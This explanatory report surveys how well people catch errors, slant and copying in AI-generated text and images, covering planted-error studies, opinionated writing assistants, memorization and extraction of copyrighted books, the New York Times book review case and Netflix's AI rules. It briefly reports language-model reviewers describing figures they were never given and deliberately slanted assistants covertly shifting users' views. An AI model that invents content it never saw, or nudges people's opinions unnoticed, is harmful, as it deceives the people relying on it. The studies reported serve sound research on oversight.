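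A high catch rate can also come with many false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. The system that caught 71 errors made 512 comments, or about 51 per paper. Some of the other comments probably identified real weaknesses in the original papers, but an editor would have had to check them all to know which.

### Planted errors and real ones

Planted errors may be easier to spot because they disturb the surrounding text. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) used a language model to insert contradictions into research papers and asked people to judge 50 of the contradictions. The raters found that 34% did not fit smoothly with the neighbouring sentences. An editor could notice the awkward join without understanding the contradiction.

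News corrections are a useful comparison because they record errors that got past a newspaper's own checks. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) examined 234 corrections in the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei*. They classed 121 of the errors as wrong words and 79 as wrong numbers, including dates and units. One article gave a figure "per barrel" that should have been "per gallon".

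They then planted similar errors in other articles and asked GPT-5.4 to find them without consulting outside sources. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed errors and false alarms, was 52.0% on the planted errors but only 16.9% on 147 real ones. This test also involved a machine rather than human reviewers, and the real errors were probably harder than average because *Nikkei*'s staff had already missed them. Those errors matter most to a publisher, though, and it could make its own tests more realistic by planting errors modelled on its past corrections.

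*To Err Is Human* (2025) reports that an AI checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI research papers, and that human researchers confirmed 263 of them. The confirmed mistakes averaged more than four per paper, in work that had passed peer review. About one in six flags was wrong.

The same checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. If it found real mistakes at that rate, the 60 papers contained about 438 mistakes, or about seven per paper. If real mistakes were harder to find, as they were in the *Nikkei* test, the total would be higher.

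A publisher can also estimate how many errors a text contains without planting any. Suppose two editors check the same text separately. The first finds ten errors and the second finds eight, including four that the first also found. The second editor therefore caught 40% of the first editor's ten. If the second editor caught the same share of all the errors, finding eight suggests a total of about 20. The estimate will be too low if both editors tend to find the same easy errors.

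### What improved error detection

Showing people where to look was the most direct help. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) gave 12 people AI-written answers about fictional company documents. The researchers had inserted up to two faults in each answer, one contradicting the documents and one unsupported by them.

Participants had five minutes to answer three quiz questions about each case and could open the documents. Everyone did 20 cases with each of four displays. Three of the displays highlighted sentences that software had classified as doubtful.

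| Display | Correct quiz answers |
|---|---|
| No highlights | 78.1% |
| Highlights in one colour | 84.4% |
| A different colour for each type of fault | 87.5% |
| Two colours and a written explanation | 86.9% |

The share of wrong answers fell from 21.9% to 12.5% with two colours. The differences between the three highlighted displays were small enough to be due to chance. Participants tended to rank the more detailed displays as more useful, although the explanations did not measurably improve their answers.

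These figures measure how well people extracted correct information, not the share of faults they caught. The highlighting was unusually reliable, marking every faulty sentence and wrongly marking only 19 of 501 sound ones. In a small additional test, Kamei and colleagues switched the labels, and participants were less accurate. A less reliable detector might therefore help a publisher less, or even do harm.

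A separate audit can also catch errors that survive on-screen warnings, as it did in the InkSync experiment.

Training has had weaker effects. ASAPbio, a non-profit concerned with scientific publishing, summarises the earlier report on the *BMJ* trial as finding that trained reviewers caught significantly more major errors than untrained ones soon after training, but that the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. Cochrane, which reviews health research, concludes that training may slightly improve error detection.

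In two trials covering 421 manuscripts, Cochrane found that emailing reviewers to remind them of reporting checklists, which list what a paper should include, probably made little or no difference to how complete the papers were. These trials only tested reminders, so a publisher might get better results by making reviewers fill in every item with a page number.

Adding the right expert seems more promising. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a review of 22 randomised trials, found that in two trials, both at the same journal, adding a reviewer with statistical expertise improved the final papers. For a travel guide, the equivalent might be an editor who knows the city.

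Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 computer science papers and had two older open-weight language models review them. The models caught 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to compare claims with the results, tables and figures.

In half of their text-only reviews, the same models also described figures they had not received. Publishers that use an AI reviewer should therefore check that the passages it criticises exist.

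Telling reviewers that AI wrote a text might make them more critical without making them more accurate. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) cites experiments with German theses in which evaluators preferred texts labelled as human-written to identical texts labelled as AI-generated, even when the labels were false.

### When people and AI work together

Most experiments on people working with AI measure the quality of the final result, rather than the number of missed errors, as planted-error tests do. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared each human-AI team with the person or the AI alone, whichever did better.

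The table gives the average difference in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores typically vary. A negative number means the team did worse than the better of the two would have done alone.

| Experiments | Average difference |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating text, images or other open-ended work | +0.19 |
| Person better than the AI alone | +0.46 |
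| AI better than the person alone | −0.54 |

Teams did better than people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations. The gain for creative tasks is based on only 34 results and could be zero, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant.

Reviewing an AI draft can involve both making decisions, as when an editor approves or rejects a finished article, and creating something, as when an editor rewrites its weak passages. Approving or rejecting may therefore be the less promising kind of review, though Vaccaro and colleagues did not test this.

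Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered more than the type of task. In one set of experiments, an AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people managed 55%. Together they reached 69%, so the people made the AI's answers worse. On bird identification, the AI again scored 73% alone, but people scored 81% and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

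If this holds for editing, adding a person will help less often as models improve. But Vaccaro and colleagues note that a person who doesn't improve average accuracy may still be worth including if they prevent rare errors with very serious consequences, such as a wrong dose in a medical leaflet.

The meta-analysis does not measure the share of errors that people caught. A team's score can rise because the person corrected the AI, or because the AI gave the person a better starting point. The meta-analysis also covers little work with generative models, and it includes only experiments that reported results for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together.

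### Writing with a biased assistant

A text can be free of factual errors and still favour one side. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. One group wrote unaided. The others received suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

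People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue for the side its suggestions favored as people who wrote unaided. Few noticed the slant. Only 10% of participants who already held the favored view said the suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those who held the opposing view.

Both assistants also shifted participants' opinions by about 0.2 standard deviations, which is a small effect, but it came from a few minutes of writing. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written unaided.

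Haste explains only part of the assistants' influence on what people wrote. On a scale from −1 to 1, the assistants moved the fastest writers' posts by 0.38. People who spent four to six minutes had ample time to write five sentences, but the assistants still moved their posts by 0.20.

An edit log would have made these posts look largely independent of the AI. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions, and only 11.5% came entirely from the assistant. The log could show whose words they were but not how far the suggestions had influenced the argument.

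Some of the same researchers found a similar result in a larger study. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports on the two experiments, which Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues conducted with 2,582 people. In the first, GPT-3.5 suggested arguments in favour of standardised testing in schools. People who wrote with it ended up nearly half a point more in favour of testing, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote unaided. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions.

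Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, and this had a weaker effect. An editor who only reads a slanted draft may therefore be less affected than the person who wrote it with the AI, which is a good reason to have someone other than the writer review it.

The second experiment used GPT-4 and four topics, including the death penalty and fracking. The researchers had asked participants for their opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how far each person's views shifted. They warned some participants about the bias before the writing task and told others immediately after it. Neither approach reduced the shift.

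These assistants were deliberately one-sided, so an ordinary one would probably have less influence on any single text. The researchers measured only short-term effects. Williams-Ceci thinks warnings might work better if they appeared beside the biased suggestions. Such warnings would resemble the highlights that helped people find factual errors, but software would first have to recognise the bias.

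### Why a slant is harder to check than an error

A reviewer can check a museum's opening date against its annual report, which stays the same whatever the reviewer believes. No such document can show whether an article on standardised testing is fair. The reviewer has to judge how much space each side deserves, and that judgement depends partly on their own opinion. If working with the text changes that opinion, it also changes the standard they use to judge the text.

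People can adopt an AI's bias even when the question has a correct answer. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants looked at 12 faces and decided whether the group was mostly happy or mostly sad. They then saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own.

Participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. They then changed it in 32.7% of the cases where the AI disagreed, but in only 0.3% of those where it agreed. Working with the AI also increased the bias in their own judgements. Deciding first did not protect them from the AI's influence, but it did leave a record of what they had thought beforehand. A publisher could create a similar record by having editors note the main arguments on each side before they read an AI draft.

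Stereotypes can spread in a similar way. In one experiment from *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, people chose character traits for men and women with the help of short descriptions by GPT-3.5. Stereotyped descriptions strengthened participants' gender stereotyping, while descriptions that challenged the stereotypes reversed it. A model's output can therefore shift a reviewer's judgement toward or away from a stereotype.

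A publisher could assign two reviewers with opposing views. If the rates from Jakesch and colleagues applied and the two judged independently, at least one would notice the slant about 37% of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.7). That is higher than 10%, but both would still miss it in most cases.

Readers who have never used the assistant may be better reviewers. Jakesch and colleagues had 500 other people label each sentence of the posts as arguing that social media was good, bad, both or neither. When more than one person labelled a sentence, they agreed 84% of the time. The researchers compared these labels with those for posts written without the assistant, and could see a slant that most of the writers had missed. A publisher could do the same with a sample of articles on one subject, though it would need some articles written without the assistant for comparison.

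Stereotypes in generated pictures can also be hard to notice, because each picture may be acceptable by itself. Suppose a publisher wants its illustrations of engineers to reflect a profession in which one in four is a woman. A single picture of a man is no evidence of bias, since three out of four should show one. But if a textbook has 20 pictures, the probability that all of them would show men by chance is about 0.3%. A reviewer who approves the pictures one at a time could examine each carefully and still miss the pattern, so someone also needs to look at all 20 together.

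## Whether reviewers can recognise copied material

Reviewers recognise copying only from works they already know or go looking for. AI companies train their models on far more text and pictures than anyone could read or view in a lifetime, so a model may reproduce a work that nobody involved in publishing the copy has seen. A reviewer who looks at all 20 textbook pictures together can notice a stereotype, but not that one of them copies a photograph the reviewer has never seen.

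### The two reviews of *Watching Over Her*

*The New York Times* published such a copy on 6 January 2026, in the book review that its union later complained about. The author and journalist Alex Preston was reviewing Jean-Baptiste Andrea's novel *Watching Over Her*, which Christobel Kent had reviewed for *The Guardian* the previous August.

FlowingData's *Writer uses AI in New York Times book review* (2026) quotes some of the overlaps. Preston's version adds a comma to Kent's phrase "lazy Machiavellian Stefano". Kent called the book "a song of love to a country of contradictions", and Preston called it "a love song to a country of contradictions".

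A reader spotted the resemblance in March. Preston admitted that an AI tool had put material from *The Guardian* into his draft. The editors wrote that he "failed to identify and remove" it, in a note reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times reportedly published book review of Watching Over Her* (2026). The *Times* stopped working with him, according to TheWrap's *New York Times Cuts Ties With Book Review Writer Over AI Use*. His review stayed online with the note and a link to Kent's review.

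Preston could have recognised the borrowed phrases only if he had read Kent's review, and critics have good reason to avoid other reviews until they finish their own. An editor could have searched for earlier reviews of the novel, the most likely source of a copied opinion about it. But copied material in a short story or an illustration could come from almost any earlier work.

### How models reproduce existing work

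The Decoder reports in *The New York Times drops freelancer whose AI tool copied* that Preston's tool apparently went online and took the passages from Kent's review. A model can also reproduce a work without going online. During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to make the right answer more likely. If a passage appears often enough in the training text, the model may store it in those weights. Researchers call this memorization, and they call it extraction when the model then reproduces the passage.

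*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books and found that memorization varied by model and book. Llama 3.1 70B produced a near-perfect copy of a Harry Potter novel when given only the first few words. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) recovered long, nearly exact parts of copyrighted books from four commercial models.

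The researchers in those experiments were trying to extract the books, which most users don't do. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni, 2025) showed that image models can copy in response to ordinary requests. Online shops that print designs to order often paste thousands of designs onto the same product photograph. An image model trained on their pages may memorise the photograph and change only the design.

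The researchers tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, an old image generator, with 108 short product phrases such as "unisex t-shirts". They added simple descriptions to the phrases and generated 11,400 images. They identified 67 copied templates, and 43 of the phrases produced at least one. When given the prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt", the generator produced the face of a real person. A designer who typed that prompt would have had no reason to suspect that the person in the picture existed.

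Yarkoni and colleagues traced sources with Google's image search and by looking through the shops' websites, where they already expected to find them. They also had 70 people compare generated images with 56 source images side by side, and the participants confirmed the copying. But a publisher's reviewer normally sees only the generated image and would first have to find the source, which is harder than comparing the two.

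With text, a reviewer also has to decide how long a match must be before coincidence becomes unlikely. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, says researchers usually require 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Cooper criticises a study that counted matches of only five words and reported that models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. The study's researchers gave the model a detailed summary of each excerpt and generated 100 versions, producing about 100 times as much text as the book contained. With that much text, phrases like "two cups on the table" could easily match by chance. The summaries might also have given the model some of the book's wording.

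Cooper accepts that the study's longest matches, which ran to hundreds of words, were real, but objects to the percentage. A publisher should be similarly wary of a plagiarism report that gives a similarity score without the length of the matches.

The 37-word standard measures what a model has memorised and is not a legal threshold. The longest passage that FlowingData quotes from Kent's review has about 35 words, so even an exact copy of it would fall just short. But the passage mentions circuses springing up on wasteland, which two critics would be very unlikely to come up with independently.

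### Liability, and the difference between copying and style

Not knowing about the copying is generally no defence to copyright infringement. In 1976 an American judge ruled that George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" infringed the copyright in "He's So Fine", although the judge accepted that Harrison had copied the tune subconsciously.

Two people who independently write the same tune do not infringe each other's copyright. A publisher may struggle to use that argument for AI output, because the model may have been trained on the original even if nobody at the publisher had encountered it. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, warns film producers about this in a guide to clearing rights. Its *Rights assessed during clearance* links the risk of infringing output to uncertainty about training data, and says producers have no control over the resulting liability.

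Under the US Copyright Act, statutory damages normally start at $750 per work, but a court can reduce them to $200 if the infringer didn't know they were infringing and had no reason to suspect it. If the infringement was wilful, damages can reach $150,000. Evidence that a publisher genuinely searched for sources could therefore reduce the damages it owes, although the court could still order it to stop selling the work.

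Copyright generally does not protect style, so an AI picture can usually imitate an illustrator's loose ink lines and pale washes without infringing. If the picture also shows the illustrator's fox, in the same scarf, leaning out of the same crooked attic window, it has probably copied protected expression.

Reviewers are likely to be much better at recognising an illustrator's style than a copy of a particular picture. If the illustrator has published 500 pictures and the reviewer has seen ten, those ten may be enough to recognise the style. But if the AI has copied one of the 500 at random, there is only a 2% chance that the reviewer has seen the original. The reviewer may therefore suspect a lawful picture because it looks familiar and miss an actual copy.

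### Experts told to look for sources

*All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) suggests that reviewers find more copying when told to look for it. Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts in language technology to examine 50 AI-generated research documents and assume that each might be plagiarised.

Gupta and Pruthi used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, to generate 36 of the documents, all research proposals. These proposals covered 12 topics that the experts had named as their specialities. For each topic, an expert received five proposals and chose three to examine. The other 14 documents were showcase examples from two earlier projects on automated research.

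The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a method that matched one or two earlier papers point by point). A 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three earlier papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi counted both 4 and 5 as plagiarism. They then emailed the earlier papers' authors to ask whether they agreed, and lowered some scores as a result.

The source authors confirmed plagiarism in 12 of the 50 documents (24%). Including cases in which nobody could reach the authors, the total was 18 (36%).

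One of the showcase examples proposed a way to measure how uncertain a language model is. It closely followed a 2023 paper but used new names, such as "resonance graph" for what the paper had called a "weighted adjacency matrix". The paper's authors confirmed the match. Experts in the earlier project, who were judging qualities such as novelty and feasibility, had not noticed the match. On average, they had rated the AI's proposals as more novel than those written by people.

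The instruction to look for sources probably explains much of the difference, but the comparison was not controlled, because the two projects used different experts and mostly different documents. People told to expect plagiarism may also see too much of it, so the check with the source authors matters. In four cases those authors lowered the score by two points or more. The study included no proposals written by people, so it does not show that AI plagiarises more than researchers do.

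Gupta and Pruthi also tested whether software could detect copying. They had GPT-4o disguise the content of 480 published papers as new proposals, then measured how many copies each tool detected. They tried the last two tools in the table on only 36 copies each.

| Method | Copies detected |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given the source paper | 88.8% |
| GPT-4o, given the source paper | 89.0% |
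| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, searching an academic database | 51.3% |
| GPT-4o, searching an academic database | 68.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from memory | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o, from memory | 32.7% |
| OpenScholar, an academic search system | 0% |
| Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker | 0% |

Most of the difficulty was in finding the source. If GPT-4o recognised 89% of copies when it had the right paper, its 68.5% score with the database suggests it found the right paper about 77% of the time. The same calculation gives 58% for Claude. Newer models would probably search better. The test contained only copies, so it does not show how often these methods would wrongly flag an original proposal as copied.

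### Fiction, images and music

The 24% figure applies to one kind of document, mostly from one older model, so it is weak evidence of how often AI-generated novels or songs copy others. The experts were also looking for copied methods. Copying a method is plagiarism in academic publishing, but copyright does not protect a method as such, so many of the documents might not have infringed copyright.

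An unknown source is also hard to find in creative work, and in some ways harder than in research. Experts in a narrow research field may know most of the important papers, and nearly all of those are in searchable databases. But no editor has read most published novels, and many are not freely searchable online. An exact sentence from a novel is easy to find if a search engine has indexed the book. A borrowed plot with new names is more like the disguised research proposals, and a tool that matches words would probably miss it too.

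Image search can find a picture without a text query, but it may fail when the model has copied only part of the picture. In the study by Yarkoni and colleagues, some copied elements appeared with a new pattern, background or angle, and some copies appeared only once. A search for near-identical outputs would have missed those.

Listeners may recognise a tune in a different key or at a different speed, but they do not always agree on what makes two songs similar. *Understanding Human Perception of Music Plagiarism Through a Computational Approach* (2026) proposes a test of how much melody, rhythm and chord progression each matter to listeners. *MelodySim* (2025) presents software that compares recordings. Its developers took 1,568 instrumental songs and made three variations of each by slightly changing features such as pitch, speed and instruments. Such software can help with a suspected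 pair of songs, just as GPT-4o and Claude recognised most copies when they had the source paper, but someone still has to supply the right song to compare.

### Netflix's rules for production partners

Netflix has published guidance on generative AI for its producers and suppliers. By July 2026, its partners had used generative AI in 300 titles that year, according to Fortune's *Netflix made 17 minutes of a documentary twice as fast* (2026).

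Partners must tell their Netflix contact about any intended use. TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production* quotes the five principles they should then check:

- The output does not recreate identifiable features of copyrighted material, or of other material the production does not own.
- The tools do not store, reuse or train on production data.
- Where possible, the tools run in a secure business environment.
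- The generated material is temporary and will not be in the finished production.
- AI does not replace performers or union-covered work without consent.

If the partner can confidently say yes to all five, telling the contact may be enough. What happens otherwise depends on the use.

| Situation | What the partner must do |
|---|---|
| "No" or "unsure" on any principle | Ask the Netflix contact before proceeding |
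| A main character, key visual element or setting central to the story | Get written approval |
| A generated poster, sign or document that will be on screen | Contact Netflix early for legal guidance, because it may need rights clearance |
| A recognisable digital copy of a performer | Get the performer's documented consent and Netflix's written approval |
| Training a model on an artist's past work to imitate the style | Get legal clearance for the work and Netflix's written approval |

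The contact sends cases to legal review when needed, and Kidscreen's *Netflix publishes a policy for GenAI in content production* (2025) confirms that only some uses need the legal team's approval. The rules are a little unclear about minor props. Netflix requires written approval for AI material in the finished production, but also says a document glimpsed in the background may count as "incidental".

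If a character reads the document aloud, Netflix wants the final version to involve legal review and "meaningful human input", a phrase it does not define. Human input may strengthen a claim to authorship, but it does not remove copied material. For example, an artist who carefully repaints an AI-generated poster may still be copying someone else's picture.

The first principle is hard to answer honestly, because a set designer who recognises nothing in a generated poster still doesn't know whether it copies something. "Unsure" would often be the accurate answer, but if every partner gave that answer, Netflix would have to examine nearly every use. In practice, many partners probably say yes when nothing looks familiar.

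Netflix's guidance on prompts is easier to check, because a supervisor can read them. Netflix tells partners not to ask for an image "inspired by McCurry's Afghan Girl", a famous photograph, or for a character with Meryl Streep's nose. But the prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt" can produce a real person's face, which nobody would expect from reading it.

The guidance asks for disclosure, written approvals and documented consent, but not for edit logs, prompt logs or records of searches. The copyright lawyer Mark Lezama pointed out in Knobbe Martens' *Mark Lezama discusses Netflix's AI content policy with World Trademark Review* that the guidance also depends on partners telling the truth. King Features' ban on AI had the same problem.

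### Clearance records and edit logs

Film producers kept records of other people's material long before generative AI. WIPO's *Rights Clearance* describes the main record, a clearance report. A legal expert goes through the script, and sometimes the individual shots, and lists songs, paintings, trademarks and anything else that might infringe someone's rights. The producer then licenses each item, replaces it, uses it differently, or keeps it and accepts the risk.

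The report needs updating whenever new material enters the production. Screenwriters can help by noting their sources in the script, including page numbers for books and the dates they visited websites. Financial backers usually want the report before they approve a project, and insurers may require legal advice before covering claims over rights.

Legal review for copied material works well when somebody knows where the material came from. A designer who hangs a real poster on the set can name it. With a generated poster, the designer can record the model and the prompt, but not which pictures influenced the result. The legal expert therefore has to search for possible sources instead of working from a list.

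A useful entry might read: "Poster, scene 12, version 4. Searched two image databases on 3 December. No close match. Approved by production counsel." It records that somebody looked for a source, where they looked, which version they used and who approved it. An edit log cannot show any of that unless the search happened inside the same software. The log can show that the designer changed the lettering and darkened the sky, which may help the studio claim copyright in those changes.

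Heavy editing is poor evidence that a work is free of copying. A writer could replace 90% of a 400-word AI draft and leave a copied 40-word sentence untouched.

A clean search is better evidence but not proof, because a search can miss copies. Suppose ten of 1,000 generated posters copy an existing work, and a search finds the source for six. After the studio removes those six, four of the remaining 994 are still copies, so the chance that a given poster is a copy has fallen from 1% to about 0.4%. A studio could estimate how many copies its searches miss by including some known copies, much as researchers plant errors to test reviewers.

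Editing can also make a copy harder to find, for instance if the designer flips or crops the picture. The studio should therefore keep both the original AI output and the final version, and search for matches to each.

Preston's tool had apparently fetched Kent's review from the web, so a log of the pages it opened could have led an editor straight to the source. A model that reproduces a memorised passage doesn't open a page, so an editor would have to search for the original even with a complete prompt log.
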